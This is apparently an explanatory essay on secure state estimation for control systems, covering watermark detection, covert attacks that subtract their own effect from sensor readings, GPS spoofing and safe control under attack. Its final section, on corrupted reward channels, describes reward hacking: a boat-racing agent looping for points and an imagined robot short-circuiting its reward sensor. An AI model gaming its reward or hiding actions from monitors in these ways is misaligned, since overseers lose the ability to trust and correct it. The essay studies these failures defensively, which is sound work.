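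The guarantee also weakens when the plant isn't stable. The error in the reported value, d = z − x, follows

d(t+1) = ad(t) + v(t+1).

If |a| is less than 1, the effect of each distortion fades, and Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that the average squared error is zero too. But a is 1 for the cart's velocity, so an attacker can add 1 metre per second to every velocity reading from the start, keep v = 0 throughout and pass both tests. The controller brings the reported velocity close to zero, so the real cart rolls backwards at about 1 metre per second. If |a| is greater than 1, the attacker can add an error that grows by the factor a at each step and still keep v = 0.

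Real detectors also have to decide from a finite window of readings. *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (Porter, Joshi and colleagues, 2018) tested four such detectors on a Segway robot following a path. One used a watermark, and the other three used only the residuals: a stateless test, a CUSUM test and a moving-average test that gives recent residuals more weight. The watermark detector consistently detected attacks that the other three missed, and the robot followed its path as well as it did without the watermark. Porter and colleagues knew of no earlier test of such detectors on a real machine.

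They also computed how far an attacker could shift the estimate without causing an alarm, and the result was comparable for all four detectors. The watermark's advantage was therefore in the kinds of attack it detected, and an attacker who stayed below the threshold could do about as much harm as without the watermark.

### Subtracting the effect of a push

Satchidanandan and Kumar's guarantee depends on the attacker not controlling the actuators. *A Decoupled Feedback Structure for Covertly Appropriating Networked Control Systems* (Smith, 2011) describes a covert attack that is possible without that restriction. The attacker adds their own input, uses a model of the system to compute its effect on every sensor, and subtracts that effect from the readings.

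Suppose the cart is at rest at 3 metres and the attacker pushes it once, at second 0, raising its velocity to 1 metre per second. The attacker's model starts with position and velocity both at zero and receives only this push. The table shows the resulting positions. In the last two columns, the controller also applies a secret push of 0.1 metres per second at second 1, as a watermark.

| Second | True position | Effect the attacker subtracts | Reported position | True position, with watermark | Reported position, with watermark |
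|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6.2 | 3.2 |

Without the watermark, the cart appears to stand still while it rolls away. If the controller adds a secret push as a watermark, the reported position still responds to that push exactly as it should. The attacker doesn't need to know about the secret push, because the amount to subtract depends only on the attacker's own push.

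In general, let P be the plant's response to an input, Π the attacker's model of that response, u the controller's input, ν the attacker's input and d the contribution of noise and disturbances. The controller receives

P(u + ν) + d − Πν = Pu + d, if Π = P.

The controller receives the same measurements it would have received without the attack. Noise, disturbances and test signals all pass through unchanged, so even perfect knowledge of their statistics doesn't help a detector.

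The attacker needs an accurate model of how the plant responds to inputs, and the ability to alter both the inputs and the readings, but doesn't need to know the controller's design or the plant's current state. The attacker must also control every sensor that responds to the push. On the cart with two position sensors and one velocity sensor, a constant position offset requires falsifying only the two position sensors. Hiding a push requires falsifying the velocity sensor too, because it would otherwise read 1 metre per second while the reported position stayed at 3. With this extra access, the attacker can move the real cart along any path, rather than only misreport its position by a fixed amount.

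Errors in the attacker's model show up in the sensor readings. If the push raises the velocity by 1.05 metres per second and the attacker subtracts only 1, the controller receives a velocity of 0.05 metres per second that its commands didn't cause, though this may look like an ordinary disturbance. Smith argues that the attacker's model is good enough if its error is smaller than the modelling error the controller can tolerate, but leaves a more precise limit to later work.

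Smith simulated the attack on an irrigation system with two canals, two sluice gates and a water-level sensor at the end of each canal. The attacker lowered the water in the first canal by 10 centimetres and kept it that far below the intended level, even after the controller raised the intended level from 0.64 to 0.94 metres. The reported levels stayed close to normal. The largest deviation was 3 centimetres, in the second canal, for ten minutes after the attack began. Smith judges that noise and small changes in flow would have hidden it, but the simulation had no sensor noise, so it didn't test this directly.

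### Why test signals can't reveal every attack

The covert attack's immunity to watermarks is an instance of a general rule that Pasqualetti and colleagues prove for linear plants. An active monitor, meaning one that adds its own signal to the plant, doesn't change which attacks are undetectable, and an attacker can design an undetectable attack without knowing that signal.

The proof uses the fact that the effects of separate inputs on a linear plant add up. Write y(x, a, m) for the readings from a plant that starts in state x, under the attack a and the monitor's signal m. Without the signal, the attack is undetectable if

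y(x₁, a, 0) = y(x₂, 0, 0)

for some states x₁ and x₂. Adding the monitor's signal adds the same response, y(0, 0, m), to both sides. The two sides remain equal, so the attack remains undetectable.

Watermarks can still detect replay attacks, because a replay overwrites the real readings and so removes the plant's response to the current watermark. The covert attack leaves that response in place because it adds a correction to the real readings. Pasqualetti and colleagues write that replay attacks "are not worst-case attacks".

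The theorem is also consistent with Satchidanandan and Kumar's guarantee. If an attacker can falsify only sensors, an undetectable attack must follow the plant's own motion, like the constant error in the cart's velocity. Such an attack has v = 0, which the guarantee allows. In a stable plant, the resulting error dies out, so the watermark prevents lasting deception. The watermark's value therefore depends on whether the plant is stable and whether the attacker controls its actuators.

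The attack an engineer should expect depends partly on how easily an attacker can learn the model. Rubio-Hernán and colleagues show in *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* that Mo and Sinopoli's scheme detects attackers who eavesdrop on the signals without trying to learn how the plant works, but not attackers who infer the model. An eavesdropper who can read both inputs and outputs has the data to infer it, so a watermark may only delay a patient attacker. *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (2017) extends the two tests to linear plants with several inputs and only partial measurements. Its proof of detection is also limited, covering only attacks of a specified form, though that form includes more than replay.

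The theorem on active monitors assumes a linear plant, but real plants have limits that break this assumption. If the covert attacker's push drives the cart against a bumper at the end of the track, the controller's secret pushes no longer move it. When the attacker then subtracts the effect of its own push from the readings, they lack the expected response to the secret pushes. An attacker who can read the controller's actual commands could supply that response by simulating the whole cart, including the effect of the watermark, and reporting the simulated positions.

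Moving the monitor may help more than improving the signal. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems*, find that the usual residual reveals less about attacks than a residual on the input, which compares the input with what the control law prescribes for the estimated state. For the cart, a monitor beside the motor could detect a push that the control law didn't prescribe. It would need untampered readings and an accurate record of what the motor received, so this works only if the attacker can't alter everything near the plant.

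### Recovering the state

When the attacker controls only some of the sensors and actuators, an estimator may still recover the true state. The inputs from the attacked actuators are unknown, so the estimator can no longer subtract their effect, and the plant has to meet a stricter condition than observability.

A plant is strongly observable if its readings determine the initial state even when the inputs are unknown. Equivalently, no input can keep every reading at zero unless the plant started in the zero state. The cart with one unspoofed position sensor is strongly observable. A push at second 0 doesn't affect the position until second 2, so the first two readings give the initial position and velocity. The estimator can compute the current velocity only a second late, because it needs the next position reading.

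If a spring pulls the cart towards 0 metres and we measure only the cart's velocity, an estimator that knows the motor's input can determine the position from the velocity readings, because the spring pulls harder the further away the cart is. But an attacker who controls the motor can hold the cart still at 5 metres by pushing exactly as hard as the spring pulls. The velocity sensor then reads zero, as it would if the cart were at rest at 0 metres. The plant is observable but not strongly observable, and more velocity sensors wouldn't change this.

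*Cyber-Physical Security of Vehicles* (Shaaban, Fourati and colleagues, 2024) analyses a car in which an attacker injects false commands into the system that helps it turn. The state is the car's sideways velocity and its rate of turn. If the only sensor measures the rate of turn, the attacker can keep that reading at zero while the car slides sideways, although the slide dies out over time. If the only sensor measures sideways acceleration, the hidden motion can grow in some cars, depending on the tyres' stiffness and the distance from each axle to the centre of gravity. With both sensors, no motion stays hidden, because the two readings determine both state variables.

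Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues (2019), in *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks*, combine strong observability with the counting argument for false sensors. They call a plant (r,s)-sparse strongly observable if it remains strongly observable when any r inputs are unknown and any s sensors are missing. Their theorem is:

*If at most r actuators and s sensors are under attack, an estimator can recover the state, possibly with a delay, if and only if the plant is (2r,2s)-sparse strongly observable.*

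The factor of 2 again comes from subtracting one explanation of the readings from another. The difference is a motion driven by at most 2r unknown inputs and detected by at most 2s sensors. If the plant is strongly observable from the remaining sensors, both explanations must start from the same state.

With no attacked actuators, this condition reduces to 2s-sparse observability, so the one-half limit on sensors still applies. Actuators have no such limit, and some plants, such as the cart with three position sensors, tolerate attacks on all of them. If any two of the cart's sensors are removed, the remaining one still determines the state, even if the motor's input is unknown. An estimator can therefore recover the cart's position and velocity while the attacker controls the motor and one of the three sensors. A covert attack on this cart would require control of all three sensors.

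Showkatbakhsh and colleagues also extend the satisfiability-based estimator to attacked actuators. Once the estimator has recovered the state over time, it can work out the false inputs as well as the false readings. But if the attacker controls the only motor, stopping the cart requires a brake that the attacker can't reach, even when the cart's position is known.

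## Do real attacks stay within the limit, and what can be done when they do not?

An estimator can guarantee recovery of the true state only if the attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors. Whether a real attacker stays below that limit depends more on what the sensors have in common than on how many the plant has.

### How many sensors real attacks have reached

In 2013, Yasser Shoukry and colleagues spoofed the wheel-speed sensors that a car's anti-lock brakes use to detect when a wheel is about to lock. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) warns that such false readings could make a driver lose control. The attack uses electromagnetic interference close to the sensor, so an attacker needs a separate device for each wheel. One device falsifies one sensor out of four, which is well within the limit. But the other three sensors give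 little protection, because anti-lock brakes are designed to react when one wheel turns more slowly than the others, and a single false reading looks the same to them.

Stuxnet, the worm that replayed old readings while it damaged centrifuges, worked from inside the industrial controllers that the readings passed through. An attacker in that position can falsify the readings of every sensor wired to the controller without capturing the sensors one at a time.

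Attacks on satellite navigation systems, such as GPS, are by far the most common today. A US Federal Aviation Administration guide for pilots, reposted in RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), distinguishes jamming from spoofing. Jamming stops a receiver from picking up the satellites' signals, while spoofing imitates those signals and can produce a false position or time. Jamming is easier for an estimator to handle because it can detect which readings are missing. The plant then only has to stay observable after losing s sensors, rather than 2s.

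Airlines' figures mostly count lost signals. IATA, the airlines' trade association, reports a provisional 57.1 GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights in 2025 in its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), about twice the 2021 rate of 28.1. Spoofing is harder to count. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* cites a workgroup's estimate of 41,000 spoofed flights in one month. The UN's aviation agency recorded only 36,253 interference events of all kinds between January 2023 and September 2024, so the totals depend heavily on who is counting and how.

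Jamming near the Strait of Hormuz was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day in November 2026, according to *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026). Three months earlier, the *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) from UKMTO, the British office that collects ships' reports, reported that interference there was below its March peak.

Spoofing may already have grounded a large ship. The shipping news site gCaptain reported that the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025, a day after other ships in the area had reported hours of GPS interference. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* cites several independent analyses that attribute the grounding to deliberate interference, though the ship's operator has not confirmed this. The reported positions of ships in the region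 had jumped by as much as 6,300 kilometres. Any monitor that uses the laws of motion would detect a jump of that size. An error of a few hundred metres that builds up slowly is much harder to notice, and it can ground a ship in a narrow channel.

### One signal, many receivers

A transmitter that imitates the satellites can reach every receiver on a ship or aircraft. The FAA slide set *GPS Interference* warns that most devices "blindly" trust the signals they receive. If the cart carries ten satellite receivers, one transmitter can add 5 metres to all ten positions. The positions still match, so comparing them does not reveal the error.

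Aircraft receivers have a built-in consistency check that compares the signals from different satellites to find a faulty one. In a well-made spoofing attack, all the fake signals fit the same false position, so the check passes, as the blog techntrek (2026) explains in an account of the FAA's guide.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The theorems about false sensors still apply if we count causes instead of devices. Suppose we group the sensors so that an attacker who falsifies one sensor in a group can falsify all of them, and suppose the attacker can reach at most one group. Any two explanations of the readings then involve at most two falsified groups in total. By the same argument as for single sensors, an estimator can recover the state if and only if the plant stays observable after we remove any two groups.

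For the cart, ten satellite receivers form one group and count as one sensor. If we add a laser rangefinder, the estimator can detect a spoofed signal but can't identify which group is false. With a third independent source, such as a camera that reads marks along the track, it can also correct the error. But it has to give each group one vote, because if each device had a vote, the ten spoofed receivers would outvote the two accurate sensors.

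Several instruments can also fail together because they are wired to the same sensor. In 2022 the bulk carrier Rosco Poplar came within 200 metres of grounding in the Great Barrier Reef, after one of its three GPS units began to give false positions. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) blamed a probable antenna fault, not an attack, in *Pilotage competency assurance safety recommendation after near grounding in Great Barrier Reef* (2024). Both electronic chart displays and the radars took their position from only one of the three units, according to ATSB's *Near grounding of Rosco Poplar, off Bond Reef, Hydrographers Passage, Queensland*.

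On an aircraft, one false signal can cause errors in many systems at once. IATA lists false "pull up" warnings, missing warnings, terrain drawn in the wrong place on the display, and false positions broadcast to controllers and other aircraft. The effects can also outlast the attack. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover.

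These cases can't show how often attackers exceed the limit, because nobody has a full record of attempts. They do suggest that the assumption is reasonable when attackers must get close to each sensor, but fails when the sensors share a signal, a network or a controller.

### One action for every candidate

When an attack exceeds the limit, the readings may still narrow the state to a few candidates. A controller can then look for an action that is safe for every candidate. Tan and colleagues develop this approach for linear plants.

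They describe safety by a margin h(x), which is zero or more as long as the plant is in a safe state. At each step, the controller may let the margin shrink by at most a fraction γ, between 0 and 1. It therefore needs an input u that satisfies

h(Ax + Bu) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x) for every candidate x.

Among the inputs that pass, it picks the one closest to what the ordinary controller wanted.

Suppose the cart has two position sensors and a velocity sensor, at most one of them false. The position sensors now read 0 and 5 metres, the cart rolls at 1 metre per second, and there is a wall at 10 metres. A push changes the velocity a second later and the position a second after that. A suitable margin is therefore the distance that will be left to the wall in one second's time, 10 − position − velocity. With γ = 0.5, this distance may at most halve each second, so the push must satisfy

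u ≤ 0.5 × (10 − position − velocity) − velocity.

The largest safe push is 3.5 if the cart is at 0 metres and 1 if it is at 5 metres. A controller that would otherwise push by 3 can therefore push by only 1. The table shows what happens if it keeps applying the largest push that is safe for both candidate positions.

| Second | Position, if the cart started at 0 | Position, if it started at 5 | Velocity | Largest safe push |
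|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 0.25 | −0.125 |

The cart never hits the wall, whichever sensor is false. But if it really started at 0, the attacker can make half of the track unusable. The cart never gets past 5 metres because the controller must always allow for the other candidate.

Sometimes no action is safe for every candidate. Suppose the cart has only two position sensors, and there are walls at 0 and 10 metres. One sensor reads 6, then 8, and the other reads 4, then 2. The cart is either at 8 metres, moving right at 2 metres per second, or at 2 metres, moving left at the same speed. To avoid hitting a wall, it needs a push of −2 or less in the first case and 2 or more in the second. Tan and colleagues' guarantee therefore holds only if, at every step, there is an action that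 is safe for every candidate.

Some safety limits can be guaranteed before the plant starts, whatever the attacker does. Tan and colleagues prove this for s-sparse observable plants with more than 2s sensors, under two conditions. If some group of p − 2s sensors can't tell two states apart, the difference between those states must not affect the safety limit, now or later. The controller must also be able to keep to the limit when it knows the state. On the cart with two position sensors and a velocity sensor, p − 2s is 1, and a single sensor can miss only a difference in position. A speed limit of 3 metres per second therefore meets the conditions, but "never pass the 10-metre mark" does not.

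If the plant isn't s-sparse observable, the attacker can leave infinitely many candidate states. For example, if a cart has one velocity sensor and one position sensor whose readings may be false, it could be anywhere. A controller could still enforce a speed limit, but it couldn't guarantee that the cart would stop before the wall.

Tan and colleagues simulated a vehicle moving in two dimensions, with two sensors for each of its four state variables. Three of the eight sensors were false. Although that is less than half, the vehicle's position along each axis can be determined from only two of the sensors, so no estimator could guarantee to correct even one false sensor. The attacker chose false readings that matched a vehicle in a different place, moving according to the model. The estimator found four candidate states, and the controller kept both the real vehicle and the fake one inside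 the permitted square. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be too slow for large plants, because it checks every combination of sensors.

Voting on one eigenvalue at a time, the fast method for plants within the limit, doesn't solve this problem. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) points out that the false version of a part of the state may now get the most votes. If q + 1 sensors observe an eigenvalue and at most s are spoofed, the true version gets at least q + 1 − s votes, so the estimator has to keep every version with at least that many. It then combines the versions for different eigenvalues and rejects any combination that conflicts with the readings of at least s + 1 sensors. The number of combinations can still grow exponentially, so Tan and colleagues also compute a bound that covers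 all the candidates without listing them. This is much faster, but it can restrict the controller more than necessary.

### Recovering the state when most sensors are false

*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) reports exact recovery with half or more of the sensors corrupted, but this relies on the corrupted sensors not agreeing with each other.

Its simplest method tries every way of removing s + 1 sensors and computes a state from the rest each time. When the removed sensors include all s spoofed ones, the result is the true state. This happens in p − s cases, because any of the p − s unspoofed sensors can be the extra one removed. The true state therefore appears at least p − s times among the results. If no other state appears as often, the estimator can identify the true state as the most frequent result.

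In one test, *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* uses a plant with four state variables and six sensors, four of them false. Removing five sensors at a time gives six estimates of the state, one from each sensor. The two honest sensors give the same state, and the four false ones give four different states. The attacker adds large, unrelated signals to the false sensors, such as a nearly constant 2,000 to one and an oscillation of size 1,500 to another.

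If a cart had five position sensors and three were spoofed, the method would work in the same way as long as the spoofed sensors gave different starting positions, such as 7, 12 and 30 metres. Only the two accurate sensors would agree. But if all three spoofed sensors gave 5 metres, the wrong position would appear three times and the right one twice.

A second method in the same paper also uses the laws of motion. It computes a state from each group of p − s sensors at successive times and discards any group whose states don't follow the model. In a test where five of six sensors gave false readings, it recovered the state from the sixth. A constant offset in the cart's position would defeat it, because such an offset fits the model.

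The paper argues that preventing recovery would be "very hard" because the attacker must know the matrices that the estimator uses and solve equations for the false readings. But an attacker who knows the model can simulate the plant from a false starting state and report the result on every captured sensor. The one-half limit protects against this attacker. The paper's recovery results don't contradict the limit, because they show that an estimator can do better against a less capable attacker.

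The paper also suggests that earlier conditions were too strict, because the attacked set has at most s members and doesn't change. But the factor of 2 applies even if the attacker never changes sensors, because two different fixed sets of attacked sensors can explain the same readings.

Common-cause spoofing, in which several receivers pick up the same false signal, is the worst case for these methods. The receivers all report the same false position, and the attacker doesn't have to coordinate them.

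### Sensors the attacker can't falsify

A trusted sensor can reduce the number of other sensors needed, because no explanation of the readings can treat it as false. If some sensors are trusted and at most s of the others are attacked, an estimator can recover the state if and only if, for every nonzero difference z between two starting states, either a trusted sensor responds to z or more than 2s of the others do. With one trusted position sensor, an estimator can recover the cart's state even if all the other sensors give false readings. A trusted velocity sensor wouldn't help locate the cart. The trusted sensor should therefore measure whatever the fewest other sensors respond to, such as the generator's rotor angle in the power grid.

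On ships and aircraft, the closest substitutes are sensors that don't use satellites. IATA advises crews to check their position against ground radio beacons, inertial navigation, air traffic control and what they can see. Harding reports that shipping companies are retraining crews in traditional navigation for the same reason. Each of these sources could be falsified, but a false satellite signal doesn't affect them directly.

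Inertial navigation is a limited check against spoofing. It adds up measured motion from a known starting point, so it would expose a sudden jump in the satellite position. But small measurement errors also add up, so a crew must tolerate a growing disagreement between the inertial and satellite positions. A spoofer who moves the false position slowly enough can stay within that tolerance.

Where signing every message would take too much time or computing power, signing a few can still limit the damage. On the parked cart, an attacker who kept the residual at 3 centimetres could move the estimate by 0.3 centimetres per second indefinitely. If every hundredth reading is signed, the attacker can't alter that reading, so its residual reveals the full error in the estimate and raises the alarm if it exceeds 3 centimetres. The attacker therefore has to bring the error back down to 3 centimetres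 before each signed reading, again at 0.3 centimetres per second. Starting from an error of 3 centimetres, the estimate can drift away for 50 seconds and must return for the next 50, so the error peaks at about 18 centimetres. If the attacker can't predict which readings are signed, any error above 3 centimetres risks an alarm. Like signing every message, this protects only the link to the estimator.

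### Testing which sensor is false

When the position sensors disagree, a controller on a linear plant can't find out which is right by pushing the cart, because a push has the same effect wherever the cart is. Many real plants aren't linear, and Andersson and Dán (2026) make use of this in *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*.

They consider plants of the form x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + g(x(t))u(t) plus noise, where g describes the effect of an input and may depend on the state. Suppose that trusting all the sensors gives the estimate x̂₀, and leaving out a suspect sensor gives x̂₁. The two estimates predict different next readings, and the difference is

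C(f(x̂₀) − f(x̂₁)) + C(g(x̂₀) − g(x̂₁))u.

If g is the same everywhere, the second term is zero and the input does not affect the difference between the predictions. Otherwise, the controller can choose u to make that difference as large as possible relative to the noise. It considers only inputs that should keep the plant safe under both estimates.

Suppose the cart's track is rough from 4 metres onwards, where a push has only half its normal effect. The position sensors read 0 and 5 metres, the velocity is 1 metre per second, and at most one sensor is false. A push of 1 raises the velocity to 2 if the cart is at 0 metres, and to 1.5 if it is at 5. Since the position sensors disagree, one of them must be false, so the velocity sensor is correct and its next reading shows which position is right. In both cases, the push also keeps the cart clear of the wall at 10 metres.

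A test push disturbs the plant, so Andersson and Dán's controller uses one only when it is unclear whether a sensor is under attack. The controller keeps a running probability of attack for each sensor, updated from a detector's alarms, and in their experiments it made a test push when this probability was between 0.5 and 0.59. It stops using sensors it classifies as false and recomputes recent estimates without them.

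They tested the method in simulation on a cart that balances a pole, with a wheel encoder, a camera and an inertial sensor. In one scenario, the attacks on the encoder and the inertial sensor overlapped for two seconds, so two of the three sensors gave false readings. In another, the attacker falsified all three in turn. Over 50 runs of each scenario, the pole fell much less often with this method than with the alternatives, which failed every time in the longer attacks. A version without test pushes did worse, especially when the attacker falsified several sensors. For instance, it took longer to start relying on the encoder again after the attack on it ended.

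The simulated attacker added fixed amounts to the readings and didn't react to the test pushes. A more capable attacker could defeat the test on the rough track by controlling the velocity sensor as well as one position sensor. If the cart started at 0 metres, the attacker could read the controller's command, compute what it would do to a cart at 5 metres, and report a velocity of 1.5. Readings from two of the three sensors would then be consistent with the wrong position, and an estimator designed for at most one false sensor would reject the correct one.

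## Does the same limit apply to a reward signal?

An agent that learns from rewards usually gets one number per step through one channel, so it has nothing to compare that number with. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines how well any agent can do when some of these numbers are wrong. One of its examples is a real agent trained on a boat racing game, which scored highly by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets while losing every race. Another is an imaginary house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

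### True and observed reward

The usual model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state. Everitt and colleagues add a second reward. The true reward R(x) is what the designers want scored in state x. A corruption function f_x, which can differ from state to state, turns it into the observed reward:

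R̂(x) = f_x(R(x)).

All rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the shower, f_x turns every true reward into 1. In a state without corruption, it leaves the true reward unchanged.

An agent's regret after t steps is the true reward the best possible policy would have collected minus the true reward the agent collected. Average regret is this difference divided by t. An average near 0 means the agent does about as well as one that knew the true rewards from the start, and the worst possible average is 1.

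To fit the cart into this model, suppose its track has ten marks a metre apart. At each step the agent moves the cart to a neighbouring mark or stays put. The true reward is a tenth of the mark's number, so it is 0.1 at mark 1 and 1 at mark 10. The agent knows which mark it is at from counting wheel turns, but it doesn't know the reward formula, and its observed reward comes from a rangefinder. A reflective sign makes the rangefinder report 10 metres at mark 1, and glare makes it report 1 metre at mark 10. An agent that maximises observed reward will park at mark 1 and get a true reward of 0.1 per step instead of 1, so its average regret approaches 0.9.

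### A world and its mirror image

Everitt and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half the worst agent's.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which the true reward of state x is 1 − R(x) and the corruption function turns a true reward r into f_x(1 − r). The observed reward is then f_x(1 − (1 − R(x))) = f_x(R(x)), the same as in the original world. The agent gets identical observations in both worlds, so it acts the same way. If it collects a true reward of G over t steps in one world, it collects t − G in the other.

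Let M and m be the most and the least true reward that any policy could collect in the original world. The most that any policy could collect in the mirror image is t − m. The agent's two regrets are therefore

M − G and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.

The agent's regrets in the two worlds add up to M − m, the largest regret possible in either world, so one of them must be at least half that. In the cart example, if we ignore travel time, M is 100 and m is 10 over 100 steps, so the agent loses at least 45 in one of the two worlds whatever it does.

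An undetectable sensor attack also works because two different states of the plant are consistent with the same readings. To get any guarantee, we have to limit the forms the corruption can take.

### Looking for the true reward

As in the theory of false sensors, Everitt and colleagues limit how many states are corrupt but not how large the corruption is. They considered assuming that the observed reward is always close to the true one, but all their examples violate that assumption. Instead, they assume that the designers may have made some states safe from corruption, and that at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt.

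One might hope that a more careful agent would do well under this assumption. Such an agent doesn't try to maximise the observed reward. It uses the observed reward as evidence, weighs all the worlds that could have produced it, and maximises the true reward it expects. Everitt and colleagues prove that this agent can do just as badly as one that simply maximises observed reward. If there are N risky states and two or more may be corrupt, both can suffer an average regret of

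1 − 1/N.

This holds even in an otherwise easy environment, where the agent can reach every state and stay in it, and where many states have high rewards.

We can follow the proof using the cart, where N is 10. Suppose the careful agent has visited all ten marks, observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 in some order, and settled on the mark it considers best. If that mark has the lowest observed reward, the reading may be genuine, and the mark's true reward is then 0.1. Otherwise, the observations also fit a world in which the agent's mark has a true reward of 0.1, the mark with the lowest observed reward has a true reward of 1, and those two readings are false. In either case, the agent's average regret approaches 0.9 in some possible world.

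With 1,000 states the figure is 0.999, even though only two of them are corrupt. Having few corrupt states does not protect the agent, because it can observe each state's reward only while it is in that state. In effect, each reward has only one sensor (p = 1), and no estimator can correct a false reading from a plant's only sensor. The theorem requires that the agent's beliefs favour one state over all others once it has seen every reward, but almost all beliefs meet this condition.

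### Learning about one state from another

The agent is better off if it can learn about a state's reward while in another state. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. In each state, the agent gets a report on the reward of a randomly chosen state, which may be a different one. Some states may give no information about others. They assume that at most q states are corrupt, meaning the reports the agent receives there may be false. In the cart example, a supervisor could describe the marks by radio, and interference could garble whatever the agent hears at certain marks.

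The smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. The agent observes a reward of 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2.

| Feedback | Rewards reported in state 1 | Rewards reported in state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Ordinary | 0 and nothing | nothing and 1 | 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1 |

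With decoupled feedback, any other pair of true rewards would mean that each state had given a false report, which the assumption excludes. With ordinary feedback, the agent can rule out only the pair 1 and 0, because that pair would make both reports false.

Fortunately for the agent, the two reports agree in this example. If the report in state 1 gave state 1 a reward of 0, and the report in state 2 gave state 1 a reward of 1, the agent could infer that one was false, but not which. Two sources are enough to detect one false report, but not to correct it.

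The general theorem covers correction. An agent can learn the true reward of every state in a finite expected time if, for each state, it can observe the reward either

- from at least one safe state, or
- from more than 2q states.

In the first case, the agent can believe the report. In the second, at most q reports are false and more than q are true. The true reports all agree, so the majority is right. If the agent gets reports at each of the cart's ten marks about the rewards at all ten, it can learn the rewards even if four marks are corrupt.

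Once the agent knows the true rewards, it can use a standard learning algorithm, and its average regret falls towards zero. The proof doesn't show that this happens quickly. In the proof, the agent wanders at random until it has heard about every state from every state, which takes at most 4D × a^(2D) × N³ steps in expectation, where a is the number of actions and D is the number of steps between the two states furthest apart. For the cart, with three actions and D = 9, this bound is about 14 trillion steps. A real agent would need far fewer, since it could drive along the track and wait at each mark.

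Everitt and colleagues use the theorem to compare ways of teaching an agent what people want. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the condition only if no state is corrupt. An agent that learns values from stories can hear about almost any situation from almost anywhere, so it could realistically have more than 2q sources. If a supervisor sometimes evaluates situations carefully, the agent may be able to receive those evaluations in a safe state, such as back in the laboratory.

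Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers the reward by watching a person act, is a borderline case. Suppose there are two rooms, and whenever the agent is in the second room, it sees the person trying to stay there. One explanation is that the person prefers the second room but manages to stay only half the time. Another is that the person prefers the first room and manages to get there half the time, but the agent misperceives what the person does in the second. Both explanations predict the same observations, and the agent learns nothing about the person's preference while it is in the first room. If the agent considers misperception less likely, it will stay in the second room forever, even if the person prefers the first.

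Later work kept this framework. *REALab* (2020) extends the model from rewards to any kind of feedback, and *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) applies decoupling to neural-network agents.

### Why the limit becomes a majority vote

The 2q in this theorem is the 2s of secure state estimation. Suppose that p sources all report the same fixed number, at most s of them falsely. We can treat the number as the state of a plant that never moves:

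x(t+1) = x(t)

y_i(t) = x(t) + e_i(t), for i = 1, …, p.

Here A is 1 and the sensor matrix C is a column of p ones. Every source responds to every nonzero difference z between two states, because Cz is just z repeated p times. The rule that more than 2s sensors must respond to each z therefore becomes

p > 2s.

The honest sources are then a majority, so the estimator only has to take a vote. This is a special case of Mao and colleagues' method, which votes on one eigenvalue at a time. Here the only eigenvalue is 1.

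The faster method of adding up discrepancies works equally well here, because it returns the median, which is correct whenever more than half of the sources are honest. It also handles small disagreements better than a vote. If honest supervisors give 0.70, 0.72 and 0.75 while two corrupted sources give 1, no value has a majority, but the median is 0.75. When fewer than half of the reports are false, the median always lies within the range of the honest ones.

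For a list of states, x is the list of their true rewards, and A is the identity matrix. A source responds to z if it reports on at least one state whose reward differs. The fewest sources respond when only one state's reward differs, so each state needs more than 2q sources. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is sufficient. The proof for sensors shows that it is also necessary if the false reports can be arbitrary and there is no safe state to consult.

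A safe state corresponds to a trusted sensor, and common causes of failure matter here as they do for sensors. Suppose the cart's agent can knock the rangefinder out of alignment, and all reports about rewards depend on the rangefinder. The state then has to include whether the rangefinder is aligned, which turns ten states into 20. The ten with a misaligned rangefinder are all corrupt. Even if the agent can hear about each state from all 20, it needs more than 20 sources, so a single fault in one device exceeds what it can tolerate.

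### What takes the place of a physical law?

Fawzi and colleagues point out that error correction over the real numbers is normally a static problem, with no dynamics to help. Correcting errors in rewards is also a static problem. On the cart, the laws of motion connect each position to the next, so a velocity sensor can reveal that a position reading has jumped. No comparable law connects the reward at mark 3 to the reward at mark 4. A source that doesn't report on a given state can't help check reports about it, and collecting more reports from a source that is always wrong doesn't help either.

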